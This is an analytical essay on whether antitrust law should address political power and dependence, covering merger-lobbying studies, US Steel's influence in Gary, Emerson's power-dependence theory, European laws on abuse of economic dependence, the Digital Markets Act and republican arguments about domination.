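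The extra money also seems to have helped dealers get the laws they wanted. Bills they favoured became 7.2 percentage points more likely to pass. Dealers typically support about seven bills a year in each state, so this means one additional law every two years. Moshary and Slattery value the extra laws at $2.8 million to the industry in the year after a merger, or about $20 per car sold. This is a rough estimate at best, because it assumes that dealers lobby exactly as much as would maximize their expected profit. Dealers may also have changed which bills they supported, which could explain part of the higher success rate.

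Most of these dealers are small businesses with one or two showrooms, and a cap on company size would affect almost none of them. Their trade is also far less concentrated than the industries that antitrust agencies usually worry about.

### Comparing whole industries

The strongest evidence against the neo-Brandeisian view comes from *Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023), which uses nearly a million records of federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017. If economic concentration leads to political concentration, a few firms should dominate lobbying in the sectors where a few firms dominate sales. The paper instead found a negative correlation between concentration in sales and concentration in lobbying, which was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. More concentrated sectors also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying.

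The companies with the most revenue are often not the ones that spend the most on lobbying. In an average year, only about 39% of the 100 firms that spent the most on lobbying were also among the 100 largest by revenue. Apple often had the highest revenue of six technology companies that McCarty and Shahshahani examined, yet from 2012 it spent less on lobbying than any of the others except Twitter. Google reported no federal lobbying before 2003 but spent the most of the six from 2011. Erik Hovenkamp points out that the second-biggest lobbyist over the whole period was the National Association of Realtors, which represents an extremely unconcentrated industry.

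These findings are compatible with the merger studies, because a comparison between industries mostly reflects differences in how much each has to gain from the government. Suppose that thousands of hospitals, which face heavy regulation, spend $50 million a year on lobbying, while three makers of garden furniture spend $1 million because few laws affect them. If two of the furniture makers merge and their industry's lobbying rises to $1.25 million, the merger has increased lobbying, but the concentrated industry still spends far less than the unconcentrated one.

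McCarty and Shahshahani also used a different measure, which was how unequally lobbying is spread within a sector. If trade associations and smaller firms also lobby more after a merger, total lobbying rises without the top spenders taking a larger share. They divided the whole economy into only twenty sectors, so a merger between car dealers in one state would hardly affect the measure.

They also found that when a firm's revenue grew by 10%, its lobbying grew by less than 10%, and this was about as true of the leading firms as of the rest. If the same pattern applied to mergers, a merged company would spend less on lobbying than the two firms had spent separately. Cowgill and his co-authors found that it spends more, which suggests that mergers affect lobbying in some way besides making companies bigger.

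Erik Hovenkamp agrees that the studies do not conflict. He concludes that concentration is not a leading cause of political influence, and he is probably right about differences between industries. But an agency deciding whether to allow a merger needs to know what that merger would change, and the before-and-after studies are better evidence of that.

### Effects on elections and representation

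In *(Market) power is (political) power!*, Basihos (2025) studied 80 countries from 1990 to 2019 and found that democracy weakened as market power grew, measured by the average markup, the gap between firms' prices and their costs. Weak democracy might also allow market power to grow, so Basihos used unexpected events at very large companies, such as a supply failure or a successful new product, to isolate changes in markups that had no political cause.

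According to one set of estimates, rising market power accounts for about a quarter of the recent worldwide decline in democracy. In a summary of the research, Basihos puts the figure for the United States at nearly 42%. Almost all of the effect comes from the largest 5% of firms, while a general rise in markups across all firms has no discernible effect. Elections became less clean, and corruption and media bias grew, but there was no measurable decline in the rule of law.

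The direction of this result is more believable than its size. A sudden crisis at a company that dominates a national economy also reduces employment and tax revenue, which can change politics regardless of what happens to markups. The study measures market power rather than concentration, so its result cannot be used to predict the effect of a particular merger.

Scheve, Serlin and White (2026) studied a single industry, steel, in *Market Power and Distorted Democracy in the Progressive Era*. Between 1880 and 1916, the three largest American steel producers increased their share of the country's capacity from 11% to 57%. They compared counties in the Midwest and Northeast where steelmaking became much more concentrated with similar counties in the same state where it did not. Where market power grew, fewer people voted, and those who did gave more support to left-wing parties that promised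 labour reform and tighter control of the trusts. Their representatives in Congress did not become more supportive of these reforms, so the gap between voters and legislators widened.

The effects were modest. Raising a county's steel market power from a middling level to near the top lowered turnout in presidential elections by 1.7 percentage points and raised the left's vote share by about 1.5 points. The main measure combines concentration with the size of the local industry, but the results are similar with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index alone.

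Scheve and his co-authors describe how a company could gain political influence in Gary, Indiana, a city that US Steel had essentially created. In the 1909 mayoral election, an employee of a US Steel subsidiary ran against Thomas Knotts, who warned workers against letting their employer tell them how to vote. On the eve of the election, the county sheriff, who belonged to the same party as the company's candidate, arrested Knotts and the entire city police force for defamation. At other times, US Steel's foremen waited outside Democratic rallies to make sure none of their men attended.

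The proposed explanation adds a third mechanism to the two in the lobbying model. High profits give workers a reason to vote for parties that would redistribute those profits, which gives the company a stronger reason to keep those workers from voting. US Steel could do this because it dominated the local labour market as well as the steel trade. Few employers dominate an American city in this way today, so these estimates are a poor guide to the present, but they show that market power can distort politics without any lobbying.

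### What lobbying spending leaves out

Lobbying expenditure is an imperfect proxy for influence. It can overstate influence when two industries each spend $10 million on opposite sides of a bill, because their efforts may offset each other. It can understate the influence of a group that nobody opposes, which may get what it wants while spending little. McCarty and Shahshahani suspect that a lack of opposition explains why American agriculture spends less on federal lobbying than any other sector despite its reputation for political power.

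Federal records also leave out state lobbying, which earns lobbyists about $2 billion a year, roughly half as much as lobbying in Washington. McCarty and Shahshahani think their figures may greatly understate Amazon's lobbying, since much of it probably concerned state sales taxes.

Some political influence doesn't count as lobbying. In The Sling's *The Abundance Movement’s Blindside*, Randy Kim, a lawyer in municipal government, lists other channels, including media ownership, lawsuits, research funding and political groups that do not disclose their donors. People also move between channels when the rules change. After Congress tightened disclosure in 2007, many lobbyists renamed themselves "strategic consultants" and kept doing the same work. After the Supreme Court lifted limits on independent political spending in *Citizens United* (2010), wealthy individuals put far more money into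 elections. Elon Musk spent over $290 million on the 2024 election. A record of corporate lobbying would include none of this spending.

McCarty and Shahshahani acknowledge these other channels but doubt that including them would reverse their findings. Research on campaign donations suggests that firms tend to use them alongside lobbying, so a firm that lobbies little is unlikely to be making up for it with donations. This is a reasonable answer for donations, but it does not cover newspapers or consultants. Kim shows that influence has moved from companies to their owners, but not that concentration caused the shift, since a fortune made in a competitive industry can buy just as many advertisements.

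A company may gain political power without spending anything on politics. *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) models a firm whose irreversible investment changes what voters will later want. Suppose a region's only power company can build a clean plant or a cheaper dirty one. Voters would like to threaten a ban on dirty power, but once the dirty plant exists, a ban would leave them without electricity. If they value electricity at 80 and avoiding the pollution at 50, they will not impose the ban. The company expects this, so it builds the dirty plant.

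If a rival could supply clean power at an extra cost of 10, voters would accept that cost to avoid pollution that does 50 of harm. The threat of a ban would then be credible, and the company could not escape regulation. This is why, in Gratton and Lee's model, a firm's ability to escape regulation matches standard measures of its market power. They expect reforms aimed at political influence to do little to reduce this ability, because the company has not lobbied, donated or persuaded anyone. They recommend ways for voters to commit in advance, such as independent oversight of an industry's technical standards.

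No one has yet tested the model systematically, but if it is right, lobbying data will not show political power in the markets where customers have the fewest alternatives.

### Whether campaign finance law is the better tool

Erik Hovenkamp thinks antitrust is the wrong remedy even if mergers do increase political influence. He compares it to a city that responds to speeding near a school by banning every car capable of more than 25 miles an hour, instead of punishing the drivers who speed there. The ban would work, but people would lose the benefit of faster cars everywhere else. In his view, breaking up productive companies to limit their lobbying is just as wasteful when the law could regulate lobbying and donations directly.

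This is a strong argument against breaking up an efficient company solely because of its politics, but a weaker one against blocking a merger. Companies that cannot merge keep their factories, products and customers, so the public loses only the improvements the merger would have brought. If a merger offers consumers small savings or none, even modest political harm could be a good reason to block it.

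The analogy also assumes that the police can enforce the speed limit. *Citizens United* sharply restricts what Congress can do about corporate political spending, as Hovenkamp acknowledges. Campaign finance law would not cover the power company in the example above, nor would it have stopped US Steel's foremen from watching political rallies. And if Zingales is right about the loop, companies already influence the legislators who would have to pass stricter rules.

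*Corporate Rules and Political Rules* (2014) takes the opposite view from Hovenkamp and treats antitrust as a form of campaign finance reform. It cites models in which political power has economies of scale, so large companies have more reason than small ones to seek profit by changing the law rather than by innovating. The evidence on mergers partly supports this, but McCarty and Shahshahani's data do not. In their data, lobbying grows more slowly than revenue, and leading firms' lobbying responds to growth much as other firms' does.

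Antitrust could not replace rules on lobbying. No merger policy would reduce the influence of the National Association of Realtors, for example, because its members are already small and numerous. The two kinds of law address different sources of influence, and governments can use both.

### Whether small firms can pool their influence

Hovenkamp's point that small firms can lobby through trade associations rests on the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine. Competitors cannot legally agree on prices, but they may jointly ask the government for laws that help them or hurt their rivals. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would harm competing trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act regulates business activity, not political activity, and added that any other reading would raise doubts under the constitutional right to petition the government. In *Pennington*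 (1965), the Court confirmed that this antitrust immunity covers joint efforts to influence officials, whatever their purpose.

Antitrust immunity for petitioning the government has limits. The cases cited in Elhauge's *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity* (2023) distinguish protected political activity from business activity, which remains subject to antitrust law. They also allow an antitrust claim against a company that obtains a patent by fraud and then enforces it. But ordinary lobbying by a trade association is immune, so if the government split a dominant company into ten, the ten could immediately form an association and lobby together.

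In *Antitrust and Corruption*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Tim Wu argues that *Noerr* was a strained decision from the start and that the Court should overrule it, since the sponsors of the early antitrust laws were worried about monopolists' influence over legislatures. Overruling it would help against deceptive or corrupt campaigns, but it would probably not stop honest joint lobbying, which the right to petition would still protect.

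Small firms can legally pool their influence through trade associations, but each has a reason to let others pay for the lobbying. Car dealers' state associations were already lobbying in 98% of the years that Moshary and Slattery studied. If this pooling had worked perfectly, mergers between dealers would have made little difference. Instead, lobbying spending rose by more than half after mergers, mostly through the same associations. Moshary and Slattery also observed free-riding directly. When a merger led the state association to lobby more, regional associations and dealers outside the merger became less likely to lobby on their own.

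Even with perfect pooling, a divided industry would be less powerful than a monopoly. In the lobbying example, two rivals that cooperated fully would pay up to 4.22 for the regulation, or 89% of what the monopolist would pay. Ten such firms would together pay at most 1.57, or 33%, because competition would erode more of the benefit. Splitting a monopoly in two might therefore do little to reduce its political influence, while a more competitive industry would gain much less from lobbying. These percentages depend on the example's assumptions, including that ten small firms can produce as cheaply as one large one.

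### Whether the First Amendment stands in the way

Hovenkamp's last objection is constitutional. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court called it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some people's speech in order to amplify that of others. *Citizens United* applied the same principle to companies. Hovenkamp expects the Court to apply it to an antitrust rule designed to limit firms' political influence. He adds that if Congress has no power to pursue this goal, it may not matter whether the Sherman Act's drafters had it in mind.

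The objection is serious for any rule that makes a company's politics a reason to act against it. If an agency blocked a merger because the two firms planned to lobby against a climate bill, it would be penalizing them for petitioning the government. A formula that counted lobbying spending against a merger would do the same.

The constitutional problem is much less serious for a general rule about mergers. A law that bars any merger creating a firm with more than 30% of a market applies equally to all companies, whether or not they lobby. It restricts only what they may buy, which is business activity under the distinction in *Noerr*, and leaves them free to say whatever they like. Supporters can also defend the law by its effect on prices. Hovenkamp's preferred remedy, limits on political spending, is more exposed to the constitutional problem because it restricts political activity directly.

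Legislators could treat the evidence on lobbying as a reason to limit mergers more strictly than they would on economic grounds alone. Courts would apply the limit using market shares, so judges would not have to decide how much political influence a company has or whether it has misused it.

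## Dependence and structural control

A company can have power over the businesses it deals with, as well as over lawmakers through lobbying. Brown Shoe had this power over independent shoe shops because it could end its agreements with them on 30 days' notice. Market shares are a poor guide to such power, which depends on where else each shop could get shoes.

The concepts of dependence and structural control describe this kind of power better. One party's dependence on another is how much it would lose if it had to switch to its best alternative. A party has structural control when its position lets it set the terms on which many others deal, whether or not it abuses that position.

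### Dependence as the source of another's power

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, criticized colleagues for ranking people as more or less powerful in general. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so it means little to call someone powerful without specifying over whom. Emerson treated power as a feature of the relation between two parties, who could be individuals or groups. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

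power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about the goals that A can help or hinder. It falls as those goals become easier to reach without A, after allowing for the drawbacks of the alternatives. For example, a home builder who needs a loan depends more on a lender if he badly wants the house and less if other lenders would give him the money.

Most relations involve some dependence on both sides. Emerson defined A's power advantage over B as B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. When A and B depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other. For example, two business partners who cannot manage without each other may each control much of what the other does.

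The economist Albert Hirschman had applied a similar idea to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade benefits both countries, but a small country that sells most of its exports to one large neighbour would struggle to find other buyers, while the neighbour could easily do without its goods. The neighbour's ability to stop trading therefore gives it influence. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought heavily from eastern Europe in the 1930s and paid more than world prices. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), a critical article on this theory, points out that Hirschman thought even "harmless" trade between rich and poor countries created power, without such generous prices and whether or not any government had planned it.

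Hirschman's book also contained the forerunner of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI supply chains, Hirschman introduced the sum of squared shares in 1945, before the economist Orris Herfindahl did. He used it to measure how far a country's trade was concentrated on a few partners, whereas merger law applies it to the firms in a market. The index can also measure how concentrated a seller's sales are across its outlets. A seller that divides its sales equally among four outlets scores 2,500, and a seller with only one outlet scores 10,000. But the index covers only the seller's current trade, and a seller with a single outlet is not very dependent on it if it could quickly move to another.

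### A better deal that increases dependence

Suppose a seller of garden tools earns 100 a year through an online platform and could earn 30 elsewhere, so its dependence on the platform is 70. The platform has thousands of similar sellers and would lose only 2 if this one left. The platform then cuts its fee, and rival platforms that cannot match the cut close down. The seller now earns 110 but would earn only 10 if it had to leave, so its dependence has risen to 100.

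| | Before the fee cut | After rivals close |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's income on the platform | 100 | 110 |
| Seller's income elsewhere | 30 | 10 |
| Seller's dependence on the platform | 70 | 100 |
| Platform's dependence on the seller | 2 | 2 |
| Platform's power advantage | 68 | 98 |

An outcome measure tracks what has happened to those affected, so it would show a gain of 10 for the seller. A capacity measure tracks what someone is able to do, whether or not they do it, so it would show that the platform has become more powerful. The platform could once have imposed costs of up to 70 before the seller left, and it can now impose up to 100. Although the seller's income has risen, the lowest income the platform could push it to accept has fallen from 30 to 10.

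If the platform had driven its rivals out of business by pricing below cost, as Khan suspected Amazon of doing, a court could treat the fee cut as predatory. But the platform may have lower costs than its rivals. In that case it would have broken no American antitrust law, and the seller would be just as dependent on it.

The increase of 30 has two causes. The fee cut alone would have raised the seller's dependence from 70 to 80, because the seller would have had more to lose by leaving. The closure of the rival platforms added the other 20 by making the seller's alternative worse. A regulator who penalized every increase in dependence would therefore penalize the platform for treating sellers well. Erik Hovenkamp argues that most big firms became big by offering the public better products or lower prices. Such firms would tend to score badly on this measure.

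If the regulator looked only at the seller's alternative, which the fee cut did not affect, it would overlook how much the seller stands to lose. A seller that earned 11 on the platform and could earn 10 elsewhere could ignore most of the platform's demands, even though its alternative is poor. A regulator using the measure sensibly would distinguish the two causes and worry mainly about the loss of alternatives.

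Emerson listed four changes that can bring an unequal relation closer to balance. In this example, the seller could lose interest in the tool trade or build up sales on its own website. The platform could come to value the seller more, perhaps because shoppers start asking for its brand. The platform could also lose its alternatives if the sellers formed a coalition. If a thousand sellers who each bring in 2 left together, the platform could lose at least 2,000, and probably more, because shoppers would find less to buy. In the United States, however, independent businesses that jointly refuse to deal with a platform risk breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act. This is one reason Khan would let small businesses coordinate when they bargain with stronger parties.

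### From dependence to influence

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* uses bargaining theory to argue that unequal dependence does not by itself give the stronger party political influence. Suppose the platform wants the seller to sign a petition against a new tax, and signing would cost the seller 5 in lost customers. The platform could threaten to remove the seller unless it signs, but it could instead use the same threat to raise the seller's fee by 5. Demanding the signature is therefore better for the platform only if the signature is worth more than 5 to it, whether the seller's dependence is 70 or 100.

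The argument also implies that a platform already charging the highest fee it can get has no leverage left to demand the signature as well. It would have to accept a lower fee in exchange. The article draws the same conclusion about a large country that sets its tariffs to extract as much as possible from its trading partners, which leaves it no leverage for political ends.

This is a good objection to the assumption that dependence will turn into political support, but it does not show that the platform lacks power. Emerson defines power by how much resistance the platform could overcome, and the platform can still choose whether to take money, a signature or nothing. The model also assumes that both sides know each other's position and that the platform can freely adjust the price. But many platforms publish a single fee for all sellers. Such a platform might find it awkward to charge one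 seller more but easy to ask that seller for a favour, particularly after a fee cut has left the seller with a lot to lose.

### Laws against abusing dependence

American antitrust law generally restricts what one firm does on its own only if the firm has monopoly power or is close to getting it. Several other countries also restrict firms that do not dominate any market but have a business partner that cannot easily leave. *The Abuse of Relative Market Power in Albania* traces Germany's rule, now section 20 of its competition act, to a 1973 amendment. The rule initially covered cases such as shops that needed a strong brand, and lawmakers later extended it to powerful buyers.

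| Country | Test of dependence | What else makes the conduct unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The weaker firm has no sufficient and reasonable way to switch, and the other firm is clearly more powerful | Unfair obstruction or unjustified discrimination |
| France | The weaker firm has no equivalent alternative | An abuse that may affect competition |
| Belgium | The weaker firm has no reasonably equivalent alternative, so the other can impose abnormal terms | An abuse that may affect competition |
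| Japan | Losing the relationship would hurt the weaker firm so much that it would accept very unfavourable demands | Unjust use of the stronger position to impose such demands |

The German test is close to Emerson's theory because it combines a lack of alternatives with something like a power advantage. The Swiss *Cartel Act* has a similar test that also depends on whether there are "adequate and reasonable opportunities" to switch. PYMNTS reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in a dispute over a quarry lease, stressed investments tied to a particular location. Such investments increase dependence because an operator cannot move roads and foundations from one quarry to another.

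The Belgian rule, in force since August 2020, has produced a useful set of decisions. The lawyer Bo De Clercq, in *Abuse of Economic Dependence under Belgian law*, explains that the rule grew out of two proposals, a German-style open standard meant to protect competition and a French-style list of specific prohibitions meant to protect individual businesses. Parliament chose the open standard. The weaker firm's alternative must be available within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and judges then compare the terms the firm received with what it could have obtained under normal market conditions.

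In April 2021, a court in Tongeren found that a weapons retailer depended on the suppliers of two brands that made up 90% of its revenue. Each brand was available from only one supplier, and the court reasoned that an end to deliveries would cost the retailer a great deal of revenue and might make the entire business worthless. A year later, the Court of Appeal in Ghent found that a shoe shop did not depend on its supplier of Dr. Martens boots, which had ended their relationship and cancelled outstanding orders. The shop sold many brands and could buy lace-up boots from other companies. The cases differed in how much of each shop's business would survive the loss of supplies.

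Timing can matter as much as the number of alternative suppliers. A children's clothing retailer was found to be dependent on its supplier in 2020 because the supplier's refusal to deliver came a few weeks before the season began. Other brands existed, but shops have to order a season's clothes well in advance. By contrast, a court in Leuven found that a defibrillator distributor was not dependent on a supplier that had raised its prices, because the distributor could turn to seven other manufacturers.

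Based on these decisions, a Belgian court would probably find that the garden tool seller depended on the platform even before the rivals closed, because it would have lost 70% of its income by leaving. But the test's results are not very predictable. A telehealth company persuaded one court that it depended on its technology supplier, then lost on appeal in 2023 because several other suppliers were available.

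None of these laws treats dependence itself as a harm. *Control of abusive practices*, a guide by Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, notes that a powerful market position is "not prohibited per se". Dependence determines which firms the rules cover, and a firm breaks the rules only by misusing its position. The platform in the example would not break any of these laws if it kept its fee low and treated sellers fairly.

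English law gives dependent firms much less protection. Times Travel, a British travel agency, earned most of its income by selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline with direct flights from the UK to Pakistan. When the two renegotiated their contract, the airline insisted that the agency give up its claims to past commissions. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this was not economic duress. Lord Hodge wrote that even a monopoly supplier may refuse to deal or insist on harsh terms, and that regulating unequal bargaining power is a matter for Parliament.

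The British response to *Questionnaire for question A* (Këllezi, 2025), an international survey of such laws, gives several reasons for this approach. Almost every contract involves some inequality, so a general rule against exploiting it would threaten many contracts that ought to stand. It could also protect inefficient distributors that suppliers might have good reasons to replace. And Times Travel could have sought a longer contract before it built its business around one airline. This last point is fair when a small firm can negotiate such protection, but much weaker for a seller that joins a platform by ticking a box to accept terms the platform can change later.

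### From a relation to a position

Dependence is a relation between two parties, while structural control is a position of power over many. They often occur together, but dependence can exist without structural control. A workshop that sells 90% of its parts to one tractor factory depends heavily on that factory, even though the factory may have no such power over anyone else.

The opposite case is a card payment network that serves two million shops, each of which would lose 3 a year if it stopped accepting the network's cards. No shop depends on the network enough to win a case in Tongeren. Yet if the network imposes a rule that costs each shop 2, every shop loses less by complying than by leaving, and together they lose 4 million. Each shop has little to gain by fighting the rule, so the shops also face the collective action problem that limits lobbying by small firms.

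In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls this kind of position "private governance". A technology company's terms of service can determine what research customers may do with a model or when they lose their accounts, and its technical standards can determine which programs work together. Individual customers could hardly negotiate any of this. Marciniak considers the risk to people's rights greatest when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and there is no effective way to have them reviewed. The first two conditions correspond closely to Emerson's two sources of dependence. Opacity and lack of review concern how the company makes its rules, which a measure of dependence leaves out.

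Structural control can be extensive even when the controller has little effect on prices. Akimitsu measures concentration at each stage of AI production and finds it much higher among suppliers of physical inputs than among developers of AI models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 1,150 for use of the leading models, below the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. It is 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, because one firm does close to 90% of it, and 10,000 for the most advanced chip-printing machines, because one company makes them all.

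Such inputs make up only a small part of the final product's cost. If an input accounts for 1% of the cost of making a product, its supplier can double the price and raise the total by only 1%. But if the supplier stops delivering and nobody else makes the input, production stops. A consumer welfare analysis that concentrated on price would therefore miss most of the supplier's power. The comparison is valid only if the market is defined around something buyers cannot replace, and Akimitsu argues that each of these production stages meets that condition. A high score in a broader market, with close substitutes outside it, would be much weaker evidence of control.

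### Separating platforms from commerce

In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Khan proposed barring dominant online platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them. A platform that sells its own garden tools has a reason to show them above an independent seller's, and it can study that seller's sales to decide which tools to copy. Khan pointed to earlier American laws of this kind. In 1906, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because coal mines owned by railroads had an advantage over independent mines that relied on the same tracks.

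Separation would remove one motive for misusing power, because the platform would have no products of its own to favour. Regulators would therefore not have to work out whether a particular search ranking was fair. Consumers might lose cheap own-brand goods, however, and the platform would still have structural control. The garden tool seller would still earn 110 on the platform and 10 elsewhere, and the platform could still raise its fee or remove the seller.

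The European Union has chosen to regulate such platforms without separating them. Its Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important gateway between businesses and consumers and have an entrenched position. The act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these thresholds:

- annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year;
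- the same core service, such as a marketplace, app store or search engine, in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU, in each of the last three years.

These thresholds are proxies for structural control. They measure a company's size and reach, but not how much its users would lose by leaving. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation partly by arguing that many of its users also used rival services. This would be a strong argument against dependence, but the EU's General Court upheld the designation in 2024.

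The thresholds can also miss important gateways. Cloud providers rent computing power mainly to other businesses, so they may have relatively few users despite being hard to replace. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as gatekeepers for cloud computing, although their cloud services did not meet the thresholds.

A gatekeeper must follow the act's rules even if nobody has shown that it harmed consumers. It may not rank its own products above similar ones from other sellers or use those sellers' private data to compete with them. It also may not stop sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. Under a rule like this, the FTC would not have to estimate what Amazon's treatment of discounting sellers had cost shoppers.

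The Commission issued its first fines under the act in April 2025, ordering Apple to pay €500 million and Meta €200 million. It found that Apple had prevented app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. It also found that Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users either let it combine their personal data for advertising or pay for a version without ads.

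The rule that Apple broke can reduce dependence directly. If the garden tool seller could tell the platform's shoppers about its own website, it might earn 50 from that site instead of 10. Its dependence would then fall from 100 to 60, while its income on the platform stayed the same.

German law has separate rules for dependence and structural control. Section 20 protects firms that depend on a particular partner. Section 19a applies to companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets" (the Bundeskartellamt's English translation). The authority first designates a company based on its position and can then prohibit specific practices. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Legal Framework*, this allows it to intervene early when large digital companies threaten competition. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld Apple's designation in March 2025, and Wolters Kluwer's *Main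 Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes continued enforcement against specific practices that year.

The Digital Markets Act and section 19a both regulate conduct. They use structural control to decide which companies must follow extra rules, but they do not make such control unlawful.

### The kindly master

Neo-Brandeisians go further and say that control is a harm even if the company never misuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence of this idea in *Republicanism* (1997), which revives the old republican tradition of thought about freedom. Pettit asks readers to imagine a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. He thinks the slave is plainly not free, even though nobody gets in his way, because he can do as he likes only while the master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any moment without answering to anyone. In the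 republican tradition, the slave suffers domination, as do the dealers whom a manufacturer could cut off at will.

The argument rests on the claim that people are unfree when they can act only with someone else's permission. Pettit supports this by pointing out that a slave has good reason to flatter his master, guess what might annoy him and keep any complaints to himself. A seller who could lose most of their income overnight has similar reasons not to criticize the platform. Sellers are far better off than slaves because they can leave and have a life outside the business, but Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees.

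If the slave's life under the kindly master is worth 60 to him, and his best alternative, running away, is worth 5, his dependence is 55. An outcome measure would record no interference, so dependence comes closer to Pettit's view. But under a cruel master, where the slave's life is worth only 10, his dependence would be 5. He would look less dominated because he has less to lose. The platform's fee cut had the same effect in reverse. Dependence therefore measures the value of what another person could take away, but it cannot be used to rank masters by how much they dominate.

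Structural control and domination can exist without each other. A master with one slave dominates him completely but has no structural control, because he does not set terms for many people. A regulated water company has structural control over a whole city, but it may dominate nobody if a public body sets its prices and customers can appeal against disconnection. Domination depends on whether anything checks the power, not on how many people it affects or how much they could lose.

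### Whether every capacity counts

Critics object that if an unused capacity to interfere counts as domination, then domination is everywhere. Any passer-by could push you into the road, and any shop could refuse to serve you. English lawyers see the freedom to refuse as important. The judges in the *Times Travel* case quoted the legal scholar Jack Beatson, who wrote that a person who may do something can generally do it "for any reason or for none". Pettit would describe almost the same freedom as a source of domination when the other party has no alternative.

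Republicans reply that only an unchecked capacity counts, and the threat of arrest checks the passer-by but not the slave's master. A shop's power to refuse a customer does little harm if there is another shop next door. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor argues from republican premises that competition protects people from domination because it lets them leave. On this view, low dependence is itself a check, and most ordinary businesses do not dominate their customers. The garden tool seller had some protection while rival platforms existed and lost most of it when they closed.

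Thomas Simpson extends the objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), arguing that the people and institutions that restrain a powerful person could themselves combine to interfere with anyone they liked. Since nobody is safe from every possible coalition, he concludes that nobody can have the freedom Pettit describes. Frank Lovett and Pettit replied in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2018) that people who might combine are not yet an agent with power over others. On this view, ten competing platforms could agree to blacklist a seller, but they do not jointly dominate it until they have some way of acting together.

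This reply is convincing when platforms would find it hard to organize a blacklist, but less so when three platforms watch each other closely and could copy each other's decisions without an agreement. It can be hard to tell a possible coalition from a real one, as in price-fixing cases.

### Whether the likelihood of use matters

Another objection is that a power someone will almost certainly never use should count for very little. In *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008), Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer each defend a view of freedom as the absence of interference that takes account of how probable interference is. If there is a 1% chance each year that the platform will remove the garden tool seller, and the seller would then lose 100, the expected loss is 1 a year. A regulator who treated this as a harm of 100 would overstate it a hundredfold.

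Pettit replies that a low probability of interference may be the result of domination. The slave could make interference less likely by flattering his master, but it would be strange to say that this makes him free. Similarly, suppose the platform removes 1% of sellers who stay quiet and 40% of those who criticize it in public. If every seller stays quiet, its records will show few removals, even though speaking out would raise a seller's expected loss from 1 to 40.

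Carter and Kramer can accept this without giving up their view. A seller that has to stay quiet to keep its place has lost the option of criticizing the platform while continuing to sell there. A good estimate of the seller's freedom would therefore consider both what the platform does now and how it would respond to each thing the seller might do. This strong answer accounts for most of what seems wrong with the platform's power.

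Such an estimate would be hard to make, partly because people adapt to the power of others. Emerson described how the weaker party in a relationship may change its values so that giving in hurts less. In his example, a woman who badly wants a man to keep dating her revises her moral views to accommodate his demands, but she remains just as dependent on him and as exposed to his next demand. Sellers may similarly come to think that criticizing platforms is unprofessional. A survey would then find few sellers who felt restricted by the platform.

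The two views still differ over a master who would never interfere, whatever the slave did. Pettit considers even this slave dominated, whereas Carter and Kramer see hardly any loss of freedom. Pettit's position is more persuasive when applied to companies than it may be for individuals, because a company's owners or managers can change suddenly. The new ones would inherit its power over sellers but not necessarily its good intentions, so the current probability of misuse may be a poor guide to the future risk.

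Counting what a company would lose by using a power helps account for how likely it is to use that power, without guessing at anyone's intentions. The platform can easily threaten the garden tool seller because it would lose only 2 by removing it. If the seller were a famous brand whose departure would lose the platform 90, the seller would still stand to lose 100, but the platform would have much more reason to hesitate. Emerson's power advantage reflects this, falling from 98 to 10. Some proposed penalties on AI systems also measure capacity, and they too could either include or leave out the loss from using a power.

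## What a power-based standard misses, and whether courts can apply it

Measures of power have gaps too. A regulator who counted only dependence would treat the platform's fee cut as a harm to the garden tool seller, even though the seller earned more because of it. Measures of size and concentration have other flaws. A court that used several measures would also need a way to choose between them when they conflict.

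### Gains from scale

*Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), a case about pooled music rights, is Erik Hovenkamp's main example of concentration that helps nearly everyone. If 500 broadcasters each want to play the work of the same 2,000 composers, they need a million separate contracts. If one pool sells all the music, they need only 2,500, one for each composer and one for each broadcaster. Yet the pool raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration from 5, assuming the composers have equal shares, to the maximum of 10,000.

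CBS argued that each of the two big pools was itself a conspiracy, because its members sold their music together at one price. It did not accuse the pools of conspiring with each other. Hovenkamp replies that many little-known musicians would sell few licences or none without a pool. A rule against concentration for its own sake would have kept the million contracts.

A neo-Brandeisian could answer that such a pool has structural control, because a broadcaster that lost its licence would have almost nothing to play. The pool does have that control, but this is a reason to supervise it rather than break it up. The two main American pools, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under court decrees since 1941, and a federal judge can set the fee when a pool and a buyer cannot agree. Khan recommends similar treatment for natural monopolies. The music pools are therefore a strong argument against a standard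 that considers only concentration, but a weaker one against a standard that lets enforcers fit the remedy to the kind of power.

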